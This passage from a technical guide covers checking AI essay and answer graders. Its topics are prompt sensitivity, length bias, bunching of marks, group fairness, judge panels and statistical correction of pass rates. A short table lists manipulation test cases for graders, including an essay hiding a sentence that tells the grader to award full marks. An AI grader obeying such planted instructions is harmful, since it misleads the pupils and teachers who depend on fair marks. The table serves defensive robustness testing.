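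P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the item's underlying quality, β_k is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the scores separate good work from bad. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but an item's θ stays the same across all of them.

Choi and colleagues then calculate prompt consistency and marginal reliability. For prompt consistency, they measure how much underlying quality varies among items that received the same score. They repeat this for each version of the prompt and divide the standard deviation of the results by their mean. A value below 0.10 is acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.70.

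On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, only 9 of 28 combinations of judge model and rated quality, such as relevance or coherence, met both limits. GPT-4o's prompt consistency was 0.05 for relevance but 0.29 for coherence, so a judge can be stable on one part of a rubric and unstable on another. These models are no longer current, so a team should run the test on its own judge.

The consistency statistic does not detect errors that shift every score equally. If a typing error in the prompt raised every score by one mark, the same items would still be grouped together and the statistic would be a perfect 0, so a team should also compare the average scores. A basic version of the test needs no item response theory. The team grades 200 essays with the original prompt and with three reworded ones, then records how far the average moves and how many essays change grade. If 11% change grade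 after rewording and only 4% do when the original prompt is run again, the wording is affecting the grades.

### Changing length and style

Evidence is mixed on whether AI graders still favour long answers. In Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length of the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They take this as a sign that the bias has shrunk since 2023, but warn that they used only one prompt for comparing answers. OpRaise found that AI essay markers gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had complex sentences, a wide vocabulary or more linking words. The effects were mostly small, but human marks had almost no relationship with the same features.

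Neither study changed the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. Longer essays may earn more marks because they contain more, and a correlation can't fully separate length from quality. The weak link with human marks makes this explanation less likely for OpRaise, but such an experiment would be more convincing.

To test a grader for bias, a team could take 50 essays and make a copy of each that is padded with repetition. A second set of copies might replace plain words with grander ones. Someone who knows the rubric should check that each edit leaves the deserved mark unchanged. Suppose the grader marks the padded copies 1.2 marks out of 20 higher on average, and the changes in mark have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% confidence interval for the average increase is about 0.6 to 1.8 marks, so pupils could gain by padding their essays.

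The team should also make edits that ought to change the mark, such as deleting the main piece of evidence or reversing a correct conclusion. A grader that gives every essay 12 out of 20 would pass every test in which the mark should stay the same.

### Errors along the scale

A grader can have the right average and still be wrong about the best and worst work. OpRaise compared AI marks with official ones for 761 psychology essays, which 125 students at three British universities had submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025. It combined the marks of the three models and counted how often the result fell in the same degree class as the human mark:

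| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks (out of 100) | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The three rates average about 50%, but the models matched the human class on only about 44% of all 761 essays, because Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of them. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried 27 prompts per model on 153 of the essays, chose the best, and included those essays in the final results.

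All three models pulled marks towards the middle. An essay that a human had marked at 75 typically received several marks fewer from the AI, and one marked at 50 received several more. The spread of AI marks was 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. Some prompts told the models how marks were usually distributed and warned them against bunching, but the problem remained even with the best prompts. In the University of Cambridge's announcement (2026), Talmi warned that relying heavily on current models would underestimate brilliance.

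Kay and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and a different subject. Their statistical model predicted that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI, while one with 80 would get about 67. A gap of 30 marks between two essays would almost disappear. Giving ChatGPT examples of human marks and feedback brought only modest and inconsistent improvement. (This is the study behind the Times Higher Education report. The 40-mark difference mentioned there was on a single criterion; for whole essays, the AI's marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above.)

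Part of this bunching may come from errors in the human marks. When one marker gives an essay 80, the high mark is often partly due to luck, and another marker would probably give it less. If the average is 66 and the correlation between two markers is 0.6, the second marker's expected mark for that essay is 66 + 0.6 × 14, or about 74. So a second person would also seem to under-mark the best essays, by about 6 marks, compared with 13 for the AI. Kay and colleagues used only one human marker per essay, and acknowledge that a consensus of several would be a better standard.

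The same reasoning applies to the spread. With a correlation of 0.6, the spread of a marker who made no random errors would be √0.6, or 77%, of an ordinary marker's. OpRaise's highest figure, 82%, would then not be a fault, but 47% clearly would be.

A team with two human marks per essay can avoid this mistake by using the first rater's marks to sort the essays and comparing the AI's marks with the second rater's. If the AI is still too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones, errors in the human marks aren't the cause, provided the two raters' errors are unrelated.

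### Differences between groups

The next step is to compare the grader's errors for different groups of writers. For each essay, the team subtracts the human mark from the AI's mark, then averages the differences for each group. Suppose pupils writing in a second language average 0.8 marks less from the AI than from people, and other pupils average 0.1 more. The AI grader then puts the second-language pupils at a relative disadvantage of 0.9 marks.

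Bunching can distort this comparison. A grader that pulls marks towards the middle will appear to favour a group with lower average marks and penalise one with higher average marks. The team should also compare pupils from different groups whose human marks are similar.

Small groups are the main difficulty. If 40 of 400 essays come from second-language pupils and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 marks, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 0.65 marks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-mark gap, the team would need about 190 second-language essays alongside the 360 others. Several essays by one student add less information than the same number by different students. A group making up 10% of OpRaise's 125 students would contain only about 12 people. OpRaise warns that AI marking may affect some groups more than others but gives no results by group.

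The human marks may also be unfair. If the raters mark down second-language pupils for grammar that the rubric doesn't cover, and the AI grader does the same, comparing its marks with theirs won't reveal the bias. To check for this, the team could add typical second-language errors to 50 essays without changing the arguments, and see whether the AI's marks for argument fall. This also works when there are too few second-language pupils to compare, although the added errors may not resemble the ones pupils make.

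### Odd and manipulative inputs

Real work includes things that nobody planned for, and some pupils will try to trick the grader. The team should decide what ought to happen in each case before running the test:

| Input | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| A blank page, or text garbled by scanning | The grader sends it to a person |
| A good essay on the wrong question | A low mark |
| The rubric's own wording, pasted in as an answer | No credit |
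| An essay with a hidden sentence telling the grader to award full marks | The same mark as without the sentence |
| A chatbot answer that opens with a refusal, then gives dangerous instructions | "Harmful" |

Safety graders need this test most, given how easily small changes to the text misled them in the experiment that Chehbouni and colleagues cite.

The results should also include software failures. In Kay and colleagues' study, ChatGPT occasionally gave a mark that the rubric didn't allow, and the researchers asked it to mark that criterion again. An automated system needs a rule for such cases, and the team should report how often the system uses it.

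Passing a manipulation test doesn't prove that a grader is safe from manipulation. If a trick fails on all 60 essays in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. That limit applies only to the tricks the team tried. Pupils can share any trick that works, so the team should vary the wording and placement of its hidden instructions, and ask people who didn't build the grader to try to fool it.

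### Kappa and rankings in the 21-judge study

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges with human votes. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its Cohen's kappa. They call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third when there are three possible verdicts. They say that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

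The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation:

| Items included | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ties left out, chance as the researchers state it | 85% | 33% | 0.78 |
| Human ties left out, only two verdicts possible | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Human ties included | about 65% | 33% | 0.48 |

The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties. Norman and colleagues don't say whether kappa does too, but a kappa of 0.48 makes sense only if it includes them. The implied agreement of 65% is also close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. If kappa does include ties, about 20 points of the gap come from including them and only about 17 from correcting for chance.

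Evenly balanced verdicts lower chance agreement, whereas Norman and colleagues say they raise it. Haldar and Hockenmaier explain that chance agreement is 50% when two labels are equally common and about 90% when one of them covers 95% of the items. The advice to correct for chance is still sound, as long as raw agreement and kappa are calculated on the same items.

The kappas look low partly because people disagree about these answers. In the MT-Bench study, two people agreed 63% of the time when ties were included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. The 21 judges had kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, so most were about as close to the human votes as another person would be.

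Disagreement among people also helps to explain why the rankings changed so much between test sets. The 13 judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench had kappas between 0.430 and 0.465, each with a margin of error of about 0.03, so chance could explain much of their order. On JudgeBench, which has correct answers, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Norman and colleagues give no margins of error because each judge graded the whole test set, but anyone using the results to predict performance on new work needs them.

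Some of the changes in rank between test sets are too large to be luck. Llama 3.3 70B ranked two places above GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three test sets. MT-Bench tests whether a grader picks the answers people prefer, and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct ones, so a team should give more weight to the test set that is closer to its own task.

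### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

In full, the minimum checks that Norman and colleagues propose are:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Run each comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times, at a temperature of 0 and with caching off.
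4. Use at least two test sets, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the test-retest score is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol takes few resources to run, and a judge that does badly on it is probably not worth testing further. But step 5 limits position bias only for very repeatable judges, so the limit would not apply to a judge with a test-retest score of 0.94 and a position bias of 0.20. A team should apply the limit to every judge and also check the flip rate. Step 3 should use the same temperature and reasoning settings as the real grader.

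The protocol leaves out human ratings of the team's own work, comparisons between groups of authors, tests for reworded prompts or manipulation, and a pilot. Step 2 doesn't apply to a grader that marks one piece of work at a time. The missing human ratings matter because, in OpRaise's results, the same three models matched the human degree class almost twice as often at Cambridge as at Manchester Metropolitan, and no public test set would have revealed that. Norman and colleagues warn that adopting only part of their protocol could create false confidence.

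### Many tests and changing models

Running all these tests on 200 essays would cost a school about $60 in model fees, at the list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 that Norman and colleagues recorded in April 2026. This assumes each essay is graded 15 times, to cover repeats, rewordings and edited copies, for a total of 3,000 gradings. Each grading uses about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 200 of output, so the total is 9 million tokens in and 600,000 out. Most of the expense is the time people spend preparing the edited essays and checking the results.

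Making many comparisons can produce false alarms. If a team makes 20 unrelated comparisons and treats any result significant at the 5% level as a fault, a perfectly fair grader has a 64% chance of appearing to have at least one. The team should choose the most important comparisons in advance and use a stricter threshold for the rest. It can then repeat any test that gave a surprising result, using new work, before changing the grader.

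A hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, may also change between the tests and real grading. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and didn't check later whether the judges had changed. OpRaise's repeat test covered only five days, so its near-identical marks are weak evidence of what the same models would give next term. A team should record the model version, settings and date of every test. It should also save a small set of essays with their scores, to run again the day before real grading starts.

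## Combining several AI judges

A panel is a group of AI judges that score the same work separately, with a rule for combining their verdicts into one. Developers who use panels hope that when one judge makes a mistake, the others will outvote it, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes.

### Why a panel should help

Suppose three judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of essays, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the essays, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. A majority vote is right in both cases, so the panel's accuracy is 89.6%. Five such judges would reach 94.2%, and nine would reach 98.0%.

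The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches 100%. The reverse also holds, so a panel can do worse than its individual members on work they usually misjudge. If three independent judges are each right on only 40% of a certain kind of essay, the majority is right on 35%.

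### Shared errors and effective votes

Real judges make some of the same mistakes. To measure this overlap, a team can record a 1 for each essay a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then correlate two judges' records. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 essays wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 essays. If they are both wrong on 10, the error correlation is (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.38.

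The average correlation across all pairs of judges gives the effective number of votes for a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

This is the same adjustment that statisticians make when the items in a sample come in clusters. At a mean correlation of 0.39, extra judges soon add very little:

| Judges | Calculation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) | 1.69 |
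| 5 | 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) | 2.18 |

However many judges the team adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.56.

The effective number of votes measures independence, not accuracy. Nine judges that guessed at random would have nine effective votes but be useless, so a team should always check the panel's accuracy too.

### The early case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones. Their panel had three models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows Cohen's kappa with human verdicts on three sets of questions:

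| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, and cost seven to eight times less. But it was barely better than its best member on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The results are stronger evidence that small models could do this simple job than that voting improved their verdicts. Still, the panel did well on all three datasets, while the best member was Haiku on two and Command R on the other.

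### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent nine AI judges on a panel were. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had been labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, split equally between those with high, moderate and low agreement among the people who labeled them.

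The mean error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In a simulation that kept each judge's error rate but made the errors independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong, so a unanimous verdict from nine models is much weaker evidence than it appears.

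On three other test sets, the panel did worse than its best member:

| Test set | Task | Panel | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | The same task with different sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | Choosing the more plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. A third method accounted for how much the judges' errors overlapped. It reached 72.4% on the main test and 94.1% on RewardBench, but only 86.2% on AlphaNLI, worse than a simple majority vote. If most of the judges make the same mistake, their votes contain little information about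 which of the others is right.

Kohli also tried different prompts. Rewording the question or listing the labels in another order made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The mean error correlation was 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation for any pair, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

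*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap in a larger group of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%, but that baseline is low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even if they came from different companies. A panel of the strongest available models may therefore be less independent than one of weaker models.

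Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three language tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli found with nine judges. The count depends partly on how it is defined. When they instead calculated how many randomly chosen people it would take to match the panel's accuracy in reproducing the spread of human opinion, they got between 2.3 and 3.75.

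### How far the negative result goes

Kohli compares the panel with the best judge, which is a demanding test because nobody can identify that judge without correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main test, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. The best judge also varied by task, with Qwen3-32B first on the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on SNLI and RewardBench. A team with no human ratings would do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random, but one that has collected ratings can find a good single judge and may not need the panel.

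The simulated accuracy of 94% probably exaggerates how much accuracy the panel lost to its judges' shared biases, because hard items lead even independent judges to make the same mistakes. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, but this grouping can't identify any pairs that are easy for people and hard for language models. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share of the shortfall explained by difficulty from 6.8% to 13.5%. A direct measure of difficulty for models might explain more of the shortfall, but it wouldn't change the panel's actual accuracy.

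All four tasks also asked judges to choose from two or three labels. A judge marking essays can instead be one or two marks too high or too low, and averaging several judges' marks will reduce these errors if they are unrelated across judges. Kohli acknowledges that errors may overlap either less or more on open-ended work.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Kohli estimated that a panel of people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. But he simulated the panel by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the 100 available, which treats annotators as interchangeable. Real people with the same lasting habit will make the same mistakes on many items, and random draws remove that overlap. Carelessness, like guessing, also raises the effective number of votes, so a higher figure doesn't prove that people are better judges.

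### Tasks on which panels helped

In some more recent studies, panels have outperformed their best members. *GradeLegal* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on grading German law students' exam scripts, which examiners mark from 0 to 18. On public law, the median mark from three large open models had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.881 with the human marks, compared with 0.790 for the best of the three. On criminal law, the lowest mark from three smaller models had a kappa of 0.488, compared with 0.336 for the best of those three.

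These gains are large, but they come from only 16 public-law scripts and 71 criminal-law scripts, and each set answers a single exam case. The researchers tried two ways of combining the marks, and a different one worked best for each panel. Taking the lowest mark may have helped because the small models were too generous. If so, subtracting a mark or two from a single model's marks might have worked as well. GPT-5 alone agreed with the examiners more closely than either panel, with kappas of 0.911 and 0.599.

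Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, made a fairer comparison with the best judge. They used one part of their labelled data to choose it and another to test it. They also tested a method that starts with no judges and adds one only if it noticeably improves predictions on labelled examples. Some judges join only for certain kinds of item. The table shows accuracy on seven tasks:

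| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Average number of selected judges used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the reasoning in maths answers | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Finding code that fails hidden tests | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| Spotting harmful answers | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Comparing how well answers follow instructions | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
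| RewardBench | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Checking hard maths answers | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

Using every judge worked better than using the best single judge on three tasks and worse on four. Using only selected judges, usually two or three per item, worked at least as well as the best single judge on six of the seven tasks. On the coding task, one "judge" was ordinary software that ran tests, which is a good way to add evidence that doesn't share a language model's mistakes. Most of the other judges were small models, so a team that starts with a stronger judge may gain less.

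### Agreement between judges and accuracy

Two judges that agree may both be right or may share a mistake. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged whether an answer was a refusal, and their Cohen's kappa across 20,548 answers was 0.942. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 answers, and each judge agreed less with their consensus (kappas of 0.857 and 0.868) than with the other judge.

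The two kinds of kappa come from different sets of answers, so the gap between them is only approximate. Both judges were still good by human standards, since the kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. But a team that measured only the agreement between the judges would have overestimated their accuracy.

Some developers don't check their AI judges against human graders. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI graders for legal answers, lists one benchmark, based on exams for Brazilian magistrates, whose developers compared its judge only with other language models. The agreement score was 0.98 out of 1, but this is no evidence that a human examiner would give the same marks.

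When human ratings aren't available, control answers can at least reveal gross errors. The team that tested the German exam scripts used such controls in a later benchmark, described in *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026). Three judges score legal essays from 0 to 100, and the median is the final score. The researchers also submitted the model solutions, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong cases, which scored 0. This check shows that the panel can recognise the best and worst possible answers, but not how accurately it scores those in between, where most real essays fall.

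Comparisons between a panel of AI judges and people also need care, because averages contain less random error than single scores. In a comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a five-judge average seemed closer to the human consensus than one person was on all three rubrics. But the panel was compared with the average of three people, and the person with a single colleague. When both were compared with the same two-person average, the person was closer on the subjective rubrics. On those rubrics, adding judges only brought the panel's average closer to the models' shared error.

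### Choosing the judges

A team should start with the single judge that performs best on the team's own material, then add another only if the combination does better. It needs one set of labelled items for choosing the judges and a separate set for testing the final panel. Suppose a panel and the best single judge give different verdicts on 40 of 400 test essays, and the panel is right on 26 of those and the single judge on the other 14. The panel is 3 percentage points more accurate, but the p-value is about 0.08, so the gain could be due to chance.

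The most accurate panel often leaves out some of the most accurate judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two that made similar mistakes. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy, yet the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The gains would probably be smaller on new items, because the researchers searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same items they used for the search.

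Three judges are enough for a first trial, because even a panel of nine would be limited by the errors its judges share. The three should be different models, since repeating one model reduces only its random errors.

If the work comes from AI models, the choice of judges can also affect the result through self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. On one of their test sets, Verga and colleagues found that each judge scored its own answers more generously than any other judge did. The problem extends to related models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the first model, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

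A developer should therefore exclude the model under test, and preferably any related models, from the panel. This is harder when several models are under test. If each judge is excluded only from scoring its own answers, different panels will score different models, and a model that grades harshly would gain an advantage because it doesn't grade itself. Using judges from companies that have no model in the comparison avoids this.

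A larger panel dilutes self-preference. If a judge gives its own answers 6 points too many out of 100, this raises their average score by 2 points in a panel of three, but by only 0.3 in a panel of 20. *Language Model Council* (2024) used this approach with 20 models that judged one another.

To measure a judge's bias, a team should compare that judge's scores with the average of the other judges' scores. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) explains that including the judge's own score pulls the average toward it, which makes the bias look smaller. If one of five judges gives an answer 80 and the other four give it 70, the gap is 10 points. The gap would look like 8 points if the team used the average of all five, which is 72.

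### Majority vote, average or veto

The right rule for combining verdicts depends on which errors matter most. Suppose three independent safety judges each catch 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones:

| Rule | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough (veto) | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Two flags (majority) | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must flag | 21.6% | 0.01% |

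The rules differ less when the judges' errors overlap. If the three judges were identical, every rule would catch 60% and wrongly flag 5%.

A veto is most useful when judges approve too much. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

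The researchers estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. With one judge, the largest error in that share was 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote reduced it to 14.8, but many verdicts were missing because the judges had replied in the wrong format. After the researchers recovered most of these, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points. Counting feedback as invalid whenever at least four of the 14 judges rejected it reduced the largest error to 2.8.

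The veto worked better for estimating totals than for judging individual pieces of feedback. It passed 95.5% of the valid feedback and caught 30.9% of the invalid. Out of 1,000 pieces, 75 of them invalid, it would pass 52 invalid ones and reject 42 valid ones. These errors almost cancel out, so the panel would report that 93.5% was valid when the true figure was 92.5%. But only about a third of the feedback it rejected would be invalid, so a teacher couldn't rely on it to filter out bad advice.

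The best number of vetoes will differ for other judges and tasks. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four worked best, and newer judges may approve feedback less readily. No veto threshold could have caught the invalid feedback that all 14 judges approved, which was more than a quarter of the total.

Marks on a scale are usually combined by taking the average or the median. If three judges give an essay 12, 13 and 19, the average is 14.7 and the median is 13. The median is less affected by one mark far from the others, but the average usually reduces ordinary random error more. Neither removes an error that all the judges share. In OpRaise's study of psychology essays, all three models gave marks too close to the middle, so combining their marks couldn't restore the missing high and low ones.

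### Sending disagreements to people

A team can have people review the items on which the judges disagree, instead of letting the majority decide every case. In Kohli's main test, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items and 36.9% of the items with split votes. Reviewing every split vote would have corrected up to 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but people would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items. The other 29 errors were in unanimous verdicts, so the team should also check a random sample of those.

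A single judge's confidence can also decide which items need more attention. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for comparisons between two answers that works in four steps:

1. Show a cheap judge a few examples of one person's past choices and ask it to compare the two answers. Repeat this with examples from four other people.
2. Average the five results. If they point the same way, the judge is confident.
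3. Accept the verdict if the confidence is above a cutoff. Otherwise, pass the item to a stronger judge and repeat the process.
4. If even the strongest judge isn't confident enough, give no verdict.

The researchers used 500 human-labeled items to set the cutoffs. They started by accepting only the most confident verdicts, then lowered the cutoff until they could no longer be statistically confident of meeting their target for agreement with people.

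In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. The system gave a verdict on 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, each with a different random split of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when judging every item. In another test, on chatbot answers, the system judged 79.1% of the items and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the verdicts. The models are now old, but the method would work with newer ones.

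The guarantee applies to the average of the accepted verdicts, so the system could still do badly on one group of writers. It also depends on new work resembling the 500 labelled items. And if the system gives no verdict on 44% of 10,000 summaries, people still have about 4,400 to read.

### Costs and mixed panels

A panel multiplies the model fees. At 2 cents per grading, one judge would cost $200 for 10,000 essays, and nine would cost $1,800. With three judges and pass-or-fail verdicts, a team can save money by calling the third only if the first two disagree. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 11.1% of verdicts. Calling Gemini 3.1 Pro only for those would have produced the same majority verdicts with about 2.1 calls per item instead of 3.

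Staff time may cost more than the fees. The team has to test each judge separately for consistency and bias, and repeat the tests if the model changes. It also needs a rule for missing verdicts, which were 9.7% of the total in the Singapore study before the researchers repaired the data.

Adding a person can increase a panel's independence more than adding several models. Two AI judges with an error correlation of 0.39 have 1.44 effective votes, and a third similar judge raises this to 1.69. If the third member is instead a person whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each judge's, the mean correlation falls to about 0.20 and the panel has about 2.15 effective votes, almost as many as Kohli's nine models. The 0.1 is an assumption, and Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would achieve this in practice. A team can measure the real correlation on its validation set if the person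 scores without seeing the AI verdicts.

A simple majority vote would lose much of this benefit, because when the two AI judges make the same mistake, they outvote the person who could have corrected it. The team should instead have a second person review any item on which the first person disagrees with both AI judges.

Scoring 10,000 essays by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours. That may be reasonable for an exam in which people already mark every script, and Ofqual's ban on AI as the only marker would also apply to a panel of models. A developer with 50,000 chatbot answers would usually do better to have people score only the answers on which the AI judges disagree and a random sample of the rest.

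## Correcting results for the grader's known errors

Once a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can use those error rates to correct an overall figure, such as a year group's pass rate or the share of a chatbot's answers that are safe.

### Why scoring more answers doesn't remove the bias

The grader that a teacher checked on 200 answers had a sensitivity of 0.9375 (on answers that should pass) and a specificity of 0.50 (on answers that should fail). On new work it will miss some passes and award others wrongly, and the two kinds of error rarely cancel out:

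| True pass rate | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 46% | 43% | 27% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 10% | 85% |
| 89% | 83% | 6% | 89% |
| 100% | 94% | 0% | 94% |

If the true rate is 46%, the grader will produce a figure of about 70%, however many answers it marks. A larger sample makes this wrong figure look more precise, because the usual margin of error falls from 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 answers to 0.09 with a million.

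These errors can also put models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) study this problem in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. In the worst case, a judge that is right 85% of the time overstates one model's score by 15 points and understates another's by 15. Dorner and colleagues also describe a judge whose own answers to true-or-false questions serve as the answer key. A model then loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so among models that get right everything the judge does, the most accurate one ranks last.

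### The correction formula

The reported rate is the sum of the correct and wrong passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

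Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.4375 for the teacher's grader. An observed pass rate of 85% becomes 0.35/0.4375, or 80%, and an observed 70% becomes 0.20/0.4375, or about 46%. The correction therefore widens the gap between two year groups with these pass rates from 15 points to about 34.

The same formula corrects safety scores. If a grader catches every harmful answer but also flags 5% of harmless ones, and it flags 14.5% of all answers, the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.145 + 0.95 − 1)/(1 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%.

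The corrected rate can be impossible. For example, it would be −11% if the teacher's grader passed 45% of a new set. A slightly negative rate can occur by chance, but one this low suggests that the error rates don't apply to the new work. Even a plausible rate only estimates the pass rate the teacher would have given, including any mistakes the teacher makes.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

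Because the specificity of 0.50 comes from only 40 failing answers, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.35 or as high as 0.65. The observed 70% would be corrected to 17% at a specificity of 0.35 and to 60% at 0.65.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that counts the error from both sets of data, the new answers and the human-rated ones. It is based on this variance:

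variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

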